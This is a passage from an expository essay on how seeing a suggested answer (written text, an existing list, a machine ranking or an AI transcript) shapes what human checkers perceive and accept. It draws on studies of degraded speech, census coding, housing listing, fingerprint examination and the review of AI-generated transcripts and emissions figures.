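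The speaker was reading a poem, so nobody said "I saw Satan". The students did not pick up the meaning of the original text either. When they sorted reversed statements into five categories, such as nursery rhymes and advertising, they got 19.4 per cent right, and chance was 20. They could still hear plenty of detail in the recordings, because they identified the sex of the speaker 98.9 per cent of the time. We can't tell from Vokey and Read's questions whether "I saw Satan" sounded like speech to the students or only seemed a fair description of the noise.

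### Reading a word before hearing it

In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013) addressed this question by asking people how clear a word sounded, instead of which word it was. They distorted single words by dividing the sound into frequency bands and replacing the sound in each band with noise that rose and fell in loudness as the original did. More bands preserve more detail. In a pilot test without text, people identified 3 per cent of words with two bands, 17 per cent with four and 68 per cent with eight.

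In the first experiment, 19 people rated the clarity of 360 such words from 1 to 8. Just before or after each word, the screen showed the same word, a different word or a row of x's. Compared with the x's, seeing the same word made the speech sound clearer, especially when the sound quality was middling. Seeing a different word made it sound less clear, and this effect grew as the sound improved, presumably because people could then tell that the written and spoken words didn't match.

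A completely different word is an easy error to catch. Another experiment, also with 19 people, included near misses, such as "pie" on the screen when the speaker said "tie". After rating the clarity, participants said whether the written and spoken words were the same. They did badly at this task, which is dependent verification of a single word. With two or four bands, they called the near misses "same" significantly more than half the time. With eight bands, they still accepted roughly half, although the pilot listeners had identified two-thirds of words unaided at that level.

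Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, because "p" and "t" are easy to confuse in distorted speech, but we can't say how many without a comparison group that didn't see the text. The clarity ratings are more informative. With two bands, people rated words that nearly matched the text about as clear as words that matched it exactly. A wrong transcript can therefore make a recording seem clearer.

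### Perception or decision?

The ratings suggest that people hear the speech differently, but a rating is still something a person reports. In *Merging information in speech recognition*, Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000) set out the opposing view. They argue that the analysis of the sound feeds into word recognition, but knowledge about words never flows back to alter that analysis. In their model, Merge, information about the sound and knowledge about words combine at a late decision stage, when someone has to say which speech sound they heard.

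They argue that the simpler account is enough. Listeners need to combine the sound with their expectations only once, and doing it at the end works as well as doing it earlier. Feeding the expectation back into the analysis of the sound adds no new information about what the speaker said, and can hide evidence that the speaker said something else. They conclude that such feedback never helps recognition and can harm it, and that no experiment requires us to assume it exists. Many other researchers replied, and in *Feedback on feedback on feedback* (2000) the three kept to their position. The Bayesian formula can't settle the argument because it gives the result of combining sound and expectation, not the stage at which listeners combine them.

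Signal detection theory looks like the obvious way to decide. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell two situations apart, from *response bias*, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the situation. Suppose the clerk hears 200 noisy messages, of which 100 contain "bank" and 100 contain "back". Without a transcript, she answers "bank" to 70 of the first hundred (her hit rate, H) and to 30 of the second (her false alarm rate, F). The two measures are

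d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Her sensitivity d′ is 1.05 and her bias c is 0. Then she hears the messages with "bank" on the screen every time, and answers "bank" to 88 of the first hundred and 55 of the second. Her d′ is still 1.05, but c has moved to −0.65. She can tell the words apart exactly as well as before, and now leans towards "bank".

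In *Can speech perception be influenced by simultaneous presentation of print?*, Frost, Repp and Katz (1988) found this pattern in an experiment. Participants had to detect whether a burst of noise contained a spoken word. The noise rose and fell in loudness exactly as the word did. When people saw the word in print, the noise sounded more like speech to them whether or not it contained any, and they became no better at detecting the speech. The effect disappeared with steady white noise, which agrees with Vokey and Read's finding that a suggestion works only if something in the sound matches it.

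Print changed the bias and not the sensitivity, but that result could come from a change in what people perceive or only in how they decide. The clerk's answers would shift in the way described if she accepted weaker evidence for "bank" than before. They would shift by the same amount if every message, including those that contained "back", now sounded more like "bank" to her. Lowering her threshold for "bank" by 0.65 produces the same answers as raising the evidence for it by 0.65 in every message. Sohoglu and colleagues make this point, and the modelling work they cite for it includes Norris, McQueen and Cutler's own paper.

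The two sides make different predictions about timing. People retain the raw sound of speech for only about 200 to 300 milliseconds. If text changes how they analyse the sound, it has to arrive before that memory fades. If it affects only a later decision, it should work just as well a second or more afterwards, because people can easily remember a word for that long. Sohoglu and colleagues had 14 people rate spoken words while the text appeared at anything from 1.6 seconds before the start of the word to 1.6 seconds after. Text that came first had the same effect however early it was. The effect began to shrink when the text came more than about 120 milliseconds after the start of the word. Allowing another 100 milliseconds for reading gives about 220 milliseconds, which is close to how long people retain the raw sound.

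The result supports a change in perception but doesn't prove one. Listeners would give similar ratings if they formed an impression as the word ended and didn't bother to revise it. Sohoglu and colleagues reply that people don't reliably neglect late information when they have unlimited time to answer, as these participants did. In any case, listening before reading has limited practical benefit for a checker like the clerk, because when she replays the message she has already read the text.

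Other evidence on this side comes from tasks where a preference for one answer can't explain the result. In an experiment by Samuel that Sohoglu and colleagues describe, listeners had to tell whether noise had replaced a speech sound or only covered it. They were worse at this in real words than in nonsense words, so their knowledge of the words had reduced their sensitivity. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* instead reports that people who could understand distorted speech were better at noticing irregularities in its rhythm. The researchers tested this partly by training one group to understand sine-wave sounds that another group heard without training. Knowing the words gives no clue to which answer about the rhythm is right, but people may pay closer attention to sounds they understand.

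Recordings of brain activity also show that text affects how the brain processes sound. Sohoglu and Davis measured how much detail about a spoken word the brain's responses contained. Improving the sound quality increased this detail when the word contradicted the text that people had just read, and reduced it when the word matched. They interpret this as a sign that the brain predicts the sound from the text and mainly registers errors in the prediction. *False but phonologically plausible linguistic priors induce cross-linguistic auditory illusions* (2026) extends this to wrong expectations, which made people hear things that were not there and also reduced the brain's electrical signs of surprise. We would expect this reduction if the brain had accepted the false words as a good match for the sound.

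But written text has only a weak influence in some settings. In *Visible Language in Speech Perception*, people identified spoken syllables while they watched the speaker's face or read a written syllable. The face had a large effect on what they reported hearing, and the writing had a much smaller one. However, a model in which the writing only biased people's answers after perception fitted the results poorly. *Multisensory integration of speech sounds with letters vs. visual speech* found that lip movements triggered an automatic brain response to a change in the sound, while text did not. The paper notes that this does not rule out an effect of text on perception.

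On balance, the evidence supports a real change in perception when the speech is badly degraded and people see the text first, as when someone checks a transcript of a poor recording. The evidence is weaker for isolated syllables, and none of these experiments directly measured how people perceive a whole false sentence, such as a disputed confession.

### What caution can correct

If the transcript has changed only the clerk's willingness to answer "bank", she can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence before giving that answer. In the example, she accepted 55 per cent of the wrong transcripts (undercorrection) and rejected 12 per cent of the right ones (overcorrection). If she becomes exactly as strict as she was without a transcript, both rates return to 30 per cent. Being stricter reduces the first error but increases the second, and a supervisor can decide which matters more.

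If the transcript has changed what she hears, this kind of caution is much less useful. A careful checker rejects words that sound doubtful and keeps the ones that sound clear, but the wrong word may now sound clear. She could in theory compensate by rejecting some words that she hears perfectly well. To do this properly she would have to know how far the transcript had shifted her hearing, which she can't observe. (Whether she is entitled to believe what she hears in this state is a separate question.)

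Fraser gives an example in which willpower does little to change what people hear. The comedian Peter Kay tells audiences that a line in a pop song goes "just let me staple the vicar", then plays them the song. The actual line is "just let me state for the record". People laugh because they hear the absurd version while knowing that it can't be right. A warning can correct what they believe about the lyric, but they still hear the wrong words.

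The theoretical dispute matters less here than it might seem, because the late "decision" in Norris, McQueen and Cutler's theory is separate from the clerk's decision to approve a transcript, and may be an automatic process whose result is all she is aware of. Even if their theory is right, telling her to concentrate on the sound might achieve nothing. Only tests of actual warnings, like the one in the Bain experiment, can show how much of the effect people can resist.

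Sohoglu and colleagues found that when the sound had four bands, people who wrongly called a near miss "same" still rated it as less clear than a true match. Asking a checker to rate clarity may therefore reveal some doubt that a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" misses. With two bands, the overall ratings didn't show this difference.

### When the text is right

The same process helps people when the text is correct. In *Prediction Errors but Not Sharpened Signals Simulate Multivoxel fMRI Patterns*, people reported 84 per cent of degraded spoken words correctly after reading the matching word, and 63 per cent after reading uninformative text. Some of this gain could come from people repeating the word on the screen, which they could do without hearing anything.

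Repetition can't explain the longer-term effect on learning. People gradually get better at understanding distorted speech, and Sohoglu and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners learned faster when they knew what the speaker was saying, especially if they knew it beforehand. This may matter to people with cochlear implants, who have to learn to understand speech from a signal much like the one in these experiments.

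Priming is therefore not an error in itself. The software that makes the clerk mishear the caller on the noisy street would help her understand most other callers.

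## What happened when coders and fingerprint examiners saw the answer first?

By the 1960s, statistical offices were measuring this problem in what statisticians call coding. People describe their work on a census form in their own words, and a clerk turns each reply into a number from a long list of occupations. The 1970 Swedish census needed more than 300 person-years of coding. Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that clerks often got 10 to 20 per cent of occupations and industries wrong. Offices therefore had a second clerk check the first one's codes, much as people now check data that an AI has extracted from documents.

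These checkers had the original reply in front of them in writing. If they approved a wrong code, street noise was not to blame.

### Checking a census code

Independent verification took more organising than dependent verification, because someone had to hide the first clerk's code from the second. Offices tried masking the codes on the form, copying the forms, and having clerks write their codes on separate sheets. They also needed a rule for settling disagreements. In the 1960 US census, three clerks coded the same reply and the census used the majority's code. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 saved money by using a third clerk only when the first two disagreed.

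Statistics Sweden used a rule of thumb that dependent checkers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged, and Lyberg and colleagues still put the share at half or more in 2012. Some of the early evidence comes from a study of the 1965 Swedish census. Three especially skilled coders independently coded a sample of forms, and the researchers treated the majority's code as correct. On an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, the first clerks had made 19 errors in 1,147 answers, and 9 of those errors (47 per cent) remained after the check. On a хard item, the person's industry, the clerks had made 80 errors in 548 answers, and 53 (66 per cent) remained.

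The result for industry probably makes the checkers look worse than they were. The three skilled coders agreed with one another on only 86 per cent of the industries, and the study charged a clerk with an error even if one of the three had chosen the same code. But on household relationships the three disagreed about only 5 answers out of 1,152. People starting from scratch could evidently code this item with little trouble, and yet the checkers left nearly half of the errors in place. (The three were better coders than the checkers, so skill may explain some of the difference.)

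Lyberg concludes that managers, who usually give the checking to their best people, should have them do the coding instead. Suppose one group of clerks gets 20 per cent of codes wrong, another gets 10 per cent wrong, and either group would miss half of the errors when checking. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10 per cent of the codes are still wrong at the end (20 × 0.5). If they swap jobs, only 5 per cent are. Lyberg found that the share of errors caught was fairly stable in practice, but that managers resisted the idea.

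A weak check matters even more when an office uses it to accept or reject whole batches of work. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, gives an example from the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles American health data. If 14 per cent of the codes in a batch are wrong, a sample check that catches every error will pass the batch about 5 per cent of the time. If the checker misses half the errors, the same sampling plan will pass it 71 per cent of the time.

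### Causes of death

The Center's hardest coding job covered the medical conditions on almost 2 million death certificates a year. It checked the 1973 codes dependently and the 1974 codes independently, with hardly any change in the staff or their instructions. The measured error rate rose from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent, probably because independent checking found errors that dependent checking had missed, rather than because the coders had become worse.

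Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared the methods on the same 8,973 certificates. They already had codes from the original coder and from two others who worked independently. They then added a dependent checker, who saw the original codes, and two experts. The first expert saw the original codes and those of one other coder, while the second saw no one else's codes. Harris and French used the second expert's codes, adjusted for her mistakes, as their best measure of the correct codes.

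By this standard, the original coders had made 1,180 errors, an error rate of 4.27 per cent. The dependent checkers caught 811 of them and missed 369, an undercorrection rate of 31 per cent. They also rejected 357 correct codes, which was little more than 1 per cent of all the correct codes but almost as many as the errors they missed. Their estimate of the error rate, 4.24 per cent, was therefore almost exactly right, although nearly a third of the codes they counted as errors were correct.

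Harris and French warn that even the 31 per cent makes the checkers look better than they would in ordinary work. Earlier studies had found that dependent checkers missed between 30 and 70 per cent of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was. Normally, the Center paid cash awards for high output, hardly anyone reviewed the checkers, and a checker had to retype only the records she changed, so agreeing was the quickest way to finish. The checkers in the study were ten of the better coders, had no production targets and knew that someone would examine their work. They also looked stricter than usual because the rules let them enter only one answer even when several were acceptable.

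We can use the same study to roughly estimate how many of these errors a blind coder would have missed. The expert who saw two coders' work put the original error rate at 4.11 per cent before any adjustment. When Harris and French counted only the errors on codes where the two coders disagreed, the rate was 3.05 per cent. The second coder had therefore also made about a quarter of the errors, without seeing the first coder's answers. A blind check would have missed these too, so it would not have done much better than the dependent checkers, who missed 31 per cent. It would also have produced 2,055 disagreements to settle, of which only 852 were the original coder's errors.

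This comparison is rough because the expert who supplied these figures had seen both codes and may have been too ready to accept a mistake that two people had made. Still, it suggests that dependent checking can come close to a single blind check when good coders have time and expect a review. Harris and French doubted that an office could provide those conditions every day without losing the savings that made dependent checking attractive.

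The same six experts, the best coders in the unit, filled both expert roles, on batches that Harris and French assigned at random. After adjustment for the experts' own mistakes, the error rate they reported for the original coders was 3.60 per cent when they could see other people's codes, about 16 per cent lower than the 4.27 per cent they reported when they could not.

Harris and French found little support for the idea that seeing the other codes reminded experts that more than one answer could be right, since the experts recorded alternative answers for about as many certificates with the codes in view (394) as without (404). But on certificates where both experts gave alternatives, the one who had seen the two coders' conflicting codes accepted both codes 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the other expert. Some of the missing errors may therefore be codes that an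 expert reasonably tolerated.

Independent coders can also make the same mistake. According to Harris, a code was correct 98.5 per cent of the time when three coders agreed on it, but only about 80 per cent of the time when two outvoted the third. In Lyberg's example, the instructions say to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later instruction says to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. When both diagnoses appear, two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote the one who read both, and the office will record the error as hers.

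Independent verification is not better for every item. Harris reports that dependent verification worked better for items that need no judgment, such as sex, age and place of birth, while independent verification was much more accurate for medical codes. This fits the Swedish results, although the household item shows that even an easy question can be checked badly. The Center kept independent verification for its medical coding and looked for cheaper ways to run it. In 1982 it went from three coders to two, with an adjudicator to settle disagreements. Together with smaller samples, this cut the staff time spent on verification by 75 per cent.

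### Houses missing from a list

The clearest comparison of the two ways of checking comes from listers, fieldworkers who walked or drove around neighbourhoods writing down addresses. Countries without a complete register of homes need these address lists to choose whom to survey. A lister can either write the list from scratch or correct an existing one.

In *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, Eckman (2010) put errors into the housing lists for 49 small areas of the United States. She removed 556 homes and added 421 false ones, choosing the places largely at random and keeping the false addresses plausible. If a street had numbers 504, 508 and 512, she might add a two-unit building at 510. Experienced listers then corrected these lists without knowing she had altered them. Other listers served as a blind comparison group, listing the same areas from scratch.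 She could compare the two groups in 46 of the areas.

| Share of homes that listers included | Listing from scratch | Correcting Eckman's list |
|---|---|---|
| Homes she left alone | 87% | 96% |
| Homes she removed | 82% | 65% |
| False homes she added | 7% | 25% |

The existing list helped people where it was right and misled them where it was wrong, as written text does with distorted speech. Listers who corrected the list were 17 percentage points less likely to include a removed home than those who had no list. (The 7 per cent in the bottom row suggests that a few of Eckman's invented homes really existed, or that she matched some addresses wrongly.)

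Eckman puts the effect of removing a home at 26 points, which includes the correctors' 9-point advantage on the homes she left alone. Including it makes sense if the correctors were better listers, who would otherwise have found more of the removed homes too. They did have more education and experience than the other group. But if the list helped them find the homes she left alone, 17 points is the fairer measure of the harm.

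Lyberg and colleagues report that listers correcting a list added only 81 per cent of the homes missing from it. In Eckman's blind arm, listers working from scratch found only 82 per cent of the removed homes, so we can't tell from the 81 per cent figure alone whether the list had any influence.

Listers were about 13 percentage points less likely to restore a missing single-family home in areas where Eckman had introduced more errors, although she had expected people to trust a list less if it was full of mistakes. Participants in the emissions study also did not become more careful after a run of wrong suggestions. People may not notice that a source is unreliable if they don't catch its errors.

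The listers' accounts suggest several reasons for going along with the list. Some said they could only trust the list when a building was locked or a boundary was unclear, and one described a general reluctance to contradict it. Effort also mattered, according to an anonymous 2010 US census worker whom Eckman quotes. The worker said supervisors told staff to accept the existing entry if they could not get into a building after two visits, and rewarded the teams that finished first. A colleague who got into one building found more than 200 illegally divided rooms, where the list had fewer than ten homes.

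Eckman's experiment is useful here because she knew which errors she had introduced. Nobody can say for certain what, if anything, David Bain said on the telephone, but the listers in her study could go and see whether a house existed. They did so and still confirmed a quarter of the false homes.

### Fingerprints from the wrong case

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American. Several other experts verified the match, and he was under arrest before the mistake came to light. The psychologist Itiel Dror wanted to know whether information about a case could change examiners' conclusions. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts that Dave Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain it could not and urged Dror not to waste his time, but they ran the test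 anyway.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. They had agreed to be tested at some unknown time within a year. A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong, and asked for an opinion. The experts had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background information.

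Only one still called the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

The experiment tested only five examiners. If they had been chosen at random, a result of four out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Dror and colleagues reply that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and nobody else had changed their mind, the rate would still be around 10 per cent (four out of 50 is 8 per cent), which would be serious in criminal cases. That is a fair defence of the claim that context can change an expert's decision, but it tells us little about how often it does.

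A bigger problem is that people also contradict themselves without any misleading story. Lyberg mentions coders who gave different codes to more than 10 per cent of items when they saw them again. Since all five experts had originally said "match", any inconsistency would have looked like an effect of the story. The experiment had no group that re-examined old matches without the story. As a partial substitute, two other experts, who knew nothing about the study or the cases, examined all five pairs and called every one a match. Ordinary inconsistency can't easily explain the difference between ten matches out of ten without the story and one out of five with it, though the ten judgments came from only two people.

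The story was also unusually strong. Someone who hears that the FBI has publicly withdrawn a match has good reason to doubt it, so the experts may have deferred to what they took to be a known fact, without seeing the prints any differently. The story also biased them against declaring a match, whereas bias towards a match is more dangerous for an innocent suspect. In an earlier laboratory study, Dror and others found that emotional background material made university students more likely to declare a match, but only when the prints were unclear.

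### The computer's first choice

Examiners now often begin with a machine's suggestions. An automated fingerprint identification system searches a database for prints that resemble the one from the crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates. When the database contains the right person, that person's print is usually at the top.

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists, each with 15 candidates, as part of their normal casework and varied where the matching print appeared. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

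This experiment is much larger than the one with the Madrid story, and the suggestion is much milder, since a position in a list is not a claim about guilt. But the examiners didn't know that someone had rearranged the candidates. In ordinary work the top print deserves more attention, so part of the effect could be a sensible habit that led to mistakes when the list was rearranged. To separate habit from bias, researchers would have to tell examiners that the order was random and see whether they still favoured the first print. Some examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list in real casework, which would also make the order uninformative.

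Seeing a candidate print can also change how good the crime-scene print looks to an examiner. Many crime-scene prints are smudged or incomplete, so an examiner first decides whether a print is clear enough to compare. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more inclined to call a print suitable when they saw it next to a non-matching print than when they saw it alone, even if it was very poor. Similarly, distorted speech sounds clearer when a nearly correct word is on the screen. The fingerprint finding is one reason to have examiners assess the crime-scene print before they see a suspect's.

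All these people had training, and the coders and listers mostly worked with material that was easy to read or see, so their errors can't all come from the kind of perceptual change that affects listeners. The cause of an error matters for what an employer can do about it. The death-certificate study suggests that a coder who agrees because changing a code takes longer may check properly if she has more time and expects a review. But an examiner has no reason to slow down if a smudged print looks clearer to him beside a suspect's.

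## How many errors do people miss when they check an AI's transcript or data?

The closest counterpart to the courtroom studies is an experiment at the University of York, in which participants had to find and correct the errors in a transcript written by speech recognition software. Harrington reports in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, that they left many of the errors in place. For example, the software wrote "Yeah I know" when the speaker had said "But yeah, no", and 60 per cent of the participants did not correct it.

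The transcript may have misled fewer than 60 per cent of them. "No" and "know" sound the same, so the two versions differ only in the word "but" and a brief "I", and some people would probably have written "yeah I know" without any help. Harrington does not mention a comparison group that worked without the transcript, which could show how many, or say how many people took part. Other participants may have noticed the difference and thought it too small to fix. Harrington takes the "no" as a denial, which would matter a lot in a police interview, but in casual English "yeah, no" is often just a way to start a sentence.

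*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives some details of an experiment that may be the pilot study Harrington and James Tompkinson presented at a conference in July 2026. Fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. The recordings were good, so poor audio can't explain this, but people can also get an unfamiliar place name wrong when they transcribe from scratch.

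Neither account gives the share of errors that people caught overall. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) offers a rough guide. It cites earlier studies in which people who corrected software transcripts removed 30 to 50 per cent of the errors, leaving at least half, much as in the old census offices. But the paper is about live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Correctors of live captions must keep up with speech that can be ten times faster than typing, so lack of time may explain many of the missed errors. They also tend to fix the errors that most affect comprehension, so the share of errors removed may understate how much the captions improve.

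British public bodies already rely on people to check AI transcripts. Probation staff use Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise their meetings, and several police forces are considering similar software for emergency calls and body-worn cameras. According to Harrington and colleagues, the Ministry of Justice publishes the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but nothing about accuracy. Staff may check only the summary, in which case they can catch an error in the transcript only if it reaches the summary and contradicts what they remember of the meeting.

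### Errors that look right and sound right

To find out what errors a checker has to deal with, Harrington and colleagues examined every error that CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper, made in transcribing about 65 minutes of speech. The speakers were 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, each recorded with his own microphone in a quiet room. These conditions were good, but the men had regional accents, which such software often handles badly. The system made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10 per cent of the transcripts. Of these errors, 59 per cent were substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), 37 per cent were missing words and 4 per cent were added words.

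Harrington and colleagues then asked whether each substitution kept the speaker's meaning, made sense in context, and sounded like the true words. Nearly 89 per cent changed the meaning. About half made no sense in context, which should make them easier to catch. Readers will suspect a mistake when they see "You sport less time", which the software wrote for "You support Leicester". But nothing looks wrong with "I didn't look at that", which it wrote for "I did look at that".

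The group's first figures appeared in a conference abstract, *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, by Harrington, Wormald and Buckley. It reported that 67 per cent of substitutions sounded moderately to very similar to the true words, and that 32.4 per cent changed the meaning but made sense in context. The full article has a similar figure for sound (68.5 per cent), but its results imply that about 40 per cent changed the meaning and still made sense. The figures for meaning probably differ because the abstract counted only considerable changes.

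The most troublesome substitutions change the meaning but still make sense and sound right. They make up 26.5 per cent of the total in the full article, or about 210 errors. That is roughly three a minute, so someone checking an hour of similar speech would face nearly 200.

The Bayesian formula suggests why people would miss these errors. The speaker could easily have said the wrong words, and they also fit the sound, so both terms are high. Fraser's invented bank account was persuasive for the same reasons. Harrington and colleagues did not test whether people miss such errors more often than other errors, and they call their sorting of the errors relatively subjective. But the pilot study supports the idea, since pronouns were among the words that most participants failed to correct. Speakers often reduce a pronoun to a single unstressed vowel, which gives a checker very little sound to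 compare with the text. In 17 places the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of you" for "both of us". In a police interview, such a swap could change who appears to have been involved in a crime.

Place names are also difficult because a checker who has seen the right name on one page can't assume that it will be right on the next. The software wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It transcribed one speaker's remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford as "You can do it in Brazil".

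Omissions leave nothing suspicious on the page. The software once skipped 11 seconds of speech, about 50 words, and someone who only read the transcript might never know. Dropping a single word can do as much damage. Harrington gives the example of "I did not do it", which becomes a confession without the "not".

The three researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's text one after another, and found that they had themselves missed several errors in the early rounds. They attribute this to priming, which they say their phonetic training did not necessarily prevent. Tiredness or inattention could have had the same effect, and they had no transcript made from scratch to compare against. The count of 1,341 is probably too low, because any error that all three missed was counted as correct.

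### Recordings that nobody can make out

Developers usually report a single figure for accuracy, the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

On 25 November 2026 the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognition software, had an average word error rate of about 4.4 per cent. The leading system's error rate was around 2 per cent on text read aloud and between 5 and 12 per cent on spontaneous speech.

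Readers can tell little from these rates about how hard the remaining errors are to catch. Harrington and colleagues show this with the sentence "I was at home". Software could write "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". Each has a word error rate of 25 per cent, even though the second is harmless and the third destroys an alibi.

Software transcribes indistinct recordings much less accurately than clear ones. In 2023 a researcher at the University of Melbourne tried eight systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with several people talking at once over the instruments. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* reports that Whisper did best but got only half of the speech right. Two months later, Whisper transcribed more of the recording but also got more of it wrong. Some of the systems made no errors on a short, clear recording.

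People did not find the rehearsal much easier. In a related experiment, 40 people transcribed part of the same recording, and the best 11 got between 50 and 62 per cent right. Speech recognition has improved since 2023, so today's systems would probably beat Whisper's score. Harrington's submission concludes that AI currently has no place in transcribing poor-quality forensic audio, but part of its evidence is an older test on a similar recording, a band rehearsal streamed on Facebook.

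In another of its examples, from a noisy pub, one system transcribed "onion bhaji" as "Nicki Minaj" and another transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". Most checkers would notice that "Nicki Minaj" was wrong, but a detective on a drugs case might accept "drug coverage". Harrington describes police officers who listened to a recording without any help from software and thought they heard people discussing drug weights. An independent expert transcript showed that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift at the gym.

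A lower error rate would not solve every problem with indistinct speech. In the 2026 analysis, Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches that they could not reliably make out, even though the recordings were good. The software wrote words for 57 of them (83 per cent) and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. It never wrote "unintelligible", which would have been the most accurate entry in all 69 places. The researchers excluded these stretches from the 10 per cent error rate because they had no true words to compare with the software's.

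Human listeners are more inclined to leave a gap. In Harrington's *Transcription in noise* (2026), 135 people transcribed short clips from mock police interviews without seeing any suggested text. They got 84.4 per cent of the words right with a little noise, 69.2 per cent with moderate noise and 49.4 per cent with heavy noise. Omissions rose from 57 per cent of their errors at the lowest noise level to 73 per cent at the highest, though people also wrote more wrong words as the noise grew.

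So a person checking the software's transcript will usually find words where a person working alone would often write nothing. The courtroom experiments, such as Clements's test of the documentary's audio, found the strongest effects in this situation. The York pilot used good recordings, so it probably understates how many errors people would miss in the transcript of a bad recording.

Levit, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Don’t Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, explain that showing transcribers the speech recognition software's transcript, which is meant to help them with unclear audio, biases what they write.

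People usually argue for showing the AI's transcript because correcting a transcript takes less work than typing one. According to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation*, this holds as long as the software gets fewer than about 30 per cent of the words wrong. CrisperWhisper's error rate was well below that limit on the York recordings, while Whisper's was well above it on the band rehearsal. But the limit only concerns efficiency, and a transcript that is quick to correct can still contain errors that the corrector will accept.

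### Checking figures from company reports

Priming can't easily make a clearly printed 533 look like 523, so the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how many errors people miss when the evidence is legible. Beck and colleagues wrote the supposed AI figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. They therefore knew exactly which figures were wrong, as Eckman did with her housing lists.

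Each participant judged ten figures, with the company's table and a short set of rules on the screen. The first three were all right or all wrong, and of the seven that counted towards the results, four were wrong. The preprint gives these results for different kinds of error:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | What a checker had to do | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare two numbers | 82% |
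| Figure from the wrong year or category | Read the table's headings | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the reporting rules | Understand and apply the rules | 31% |

Eckman's course for AAPOR (2026), the American association of opinion researchers, included an example of the first kind. The table gives a company's emissions as 533 tonnes, the AI gives 523, and the participant has to say whether the AI's figure is correct.

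People missed about a third of the errors, if the wrong year and the wrong category count as separate types and all four types count equally. That average depends heavily on which errors Beck and colleagues chose to include. Checking the output of a tool that mostly mixes up digits would be easier than checking that of one that misapplies accounting rules.

Rejecting 31 per cent of the wrong figures is worse than chance, because tossing a coin would reject half of them. Something must have drawn participants towards the wrong answer. It may have been the AI's suggestion, but the table alone could also have misled them if it contained a figure that looked right to anyone who didn't know the rules.

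We should not read too much into the exact differences between the rows. With four wrong figures and four types of error, there was only about one table for each type, although participants who started with three wrong figures saw a few more. One company's table may be more confusing than another's. Beck and colleagues report that accuracy was unusually low on two tables, from BlackBerry and JetBlue. The BlackBerry table was the one on which most participants rejected a correct figure. The JetBlue table may account for much of the 31 per cent.

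Beck and colleagues published the journal version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, with the same 2,784 participants and the same main findings. Its abstract is more restrained. In the preprint, they attributed "dangerous overreliance" to people who favoured automation, but in the journal abstract they wrote that such people more often accepted incorrect suggestions. They also added that the AI's early mistakes made no meaningful difference, which they had left out of the preprint's abstract.

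### Who caught more errors

Both versions report that attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although in the preprint they also rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy depends partly on the design. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, rejecting everything would have scored 57 per cent and accepting everything 43 per cent. With software that is right 95 per cent of the time, those scores would be 5 and 95 per cent. Sceptics might still catch more errors there, but their false alarms could do more harm than the errors they caught would have done.

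Only 1,230 participants had answered the survey about AI. Beck and colleagues recruited the rest separately, and these participants performed much like the people who favoured AI. An employer who hires checkers without asking about their attitudes to AI may therefore get people who accept too many of the AI's suggestions.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate tenth would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 everyone earned. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. It also couldn't help people who didn't understand the rules, however hard they tried.

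Haste doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, and they spent no longer on wrong figures than on correct ones. In a statistical model that controlled for their attitudes and backgrounds, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Telling everyone to take longer might therefore increase both.

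It would be more promising to change the requirement to type in the right value, which made people flag fewer figures. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects. Flagging a figure would then create no extra work for the person judging it. But the requirement had also reduced overcorrection, so the second group would probably receive more figures that were already right.

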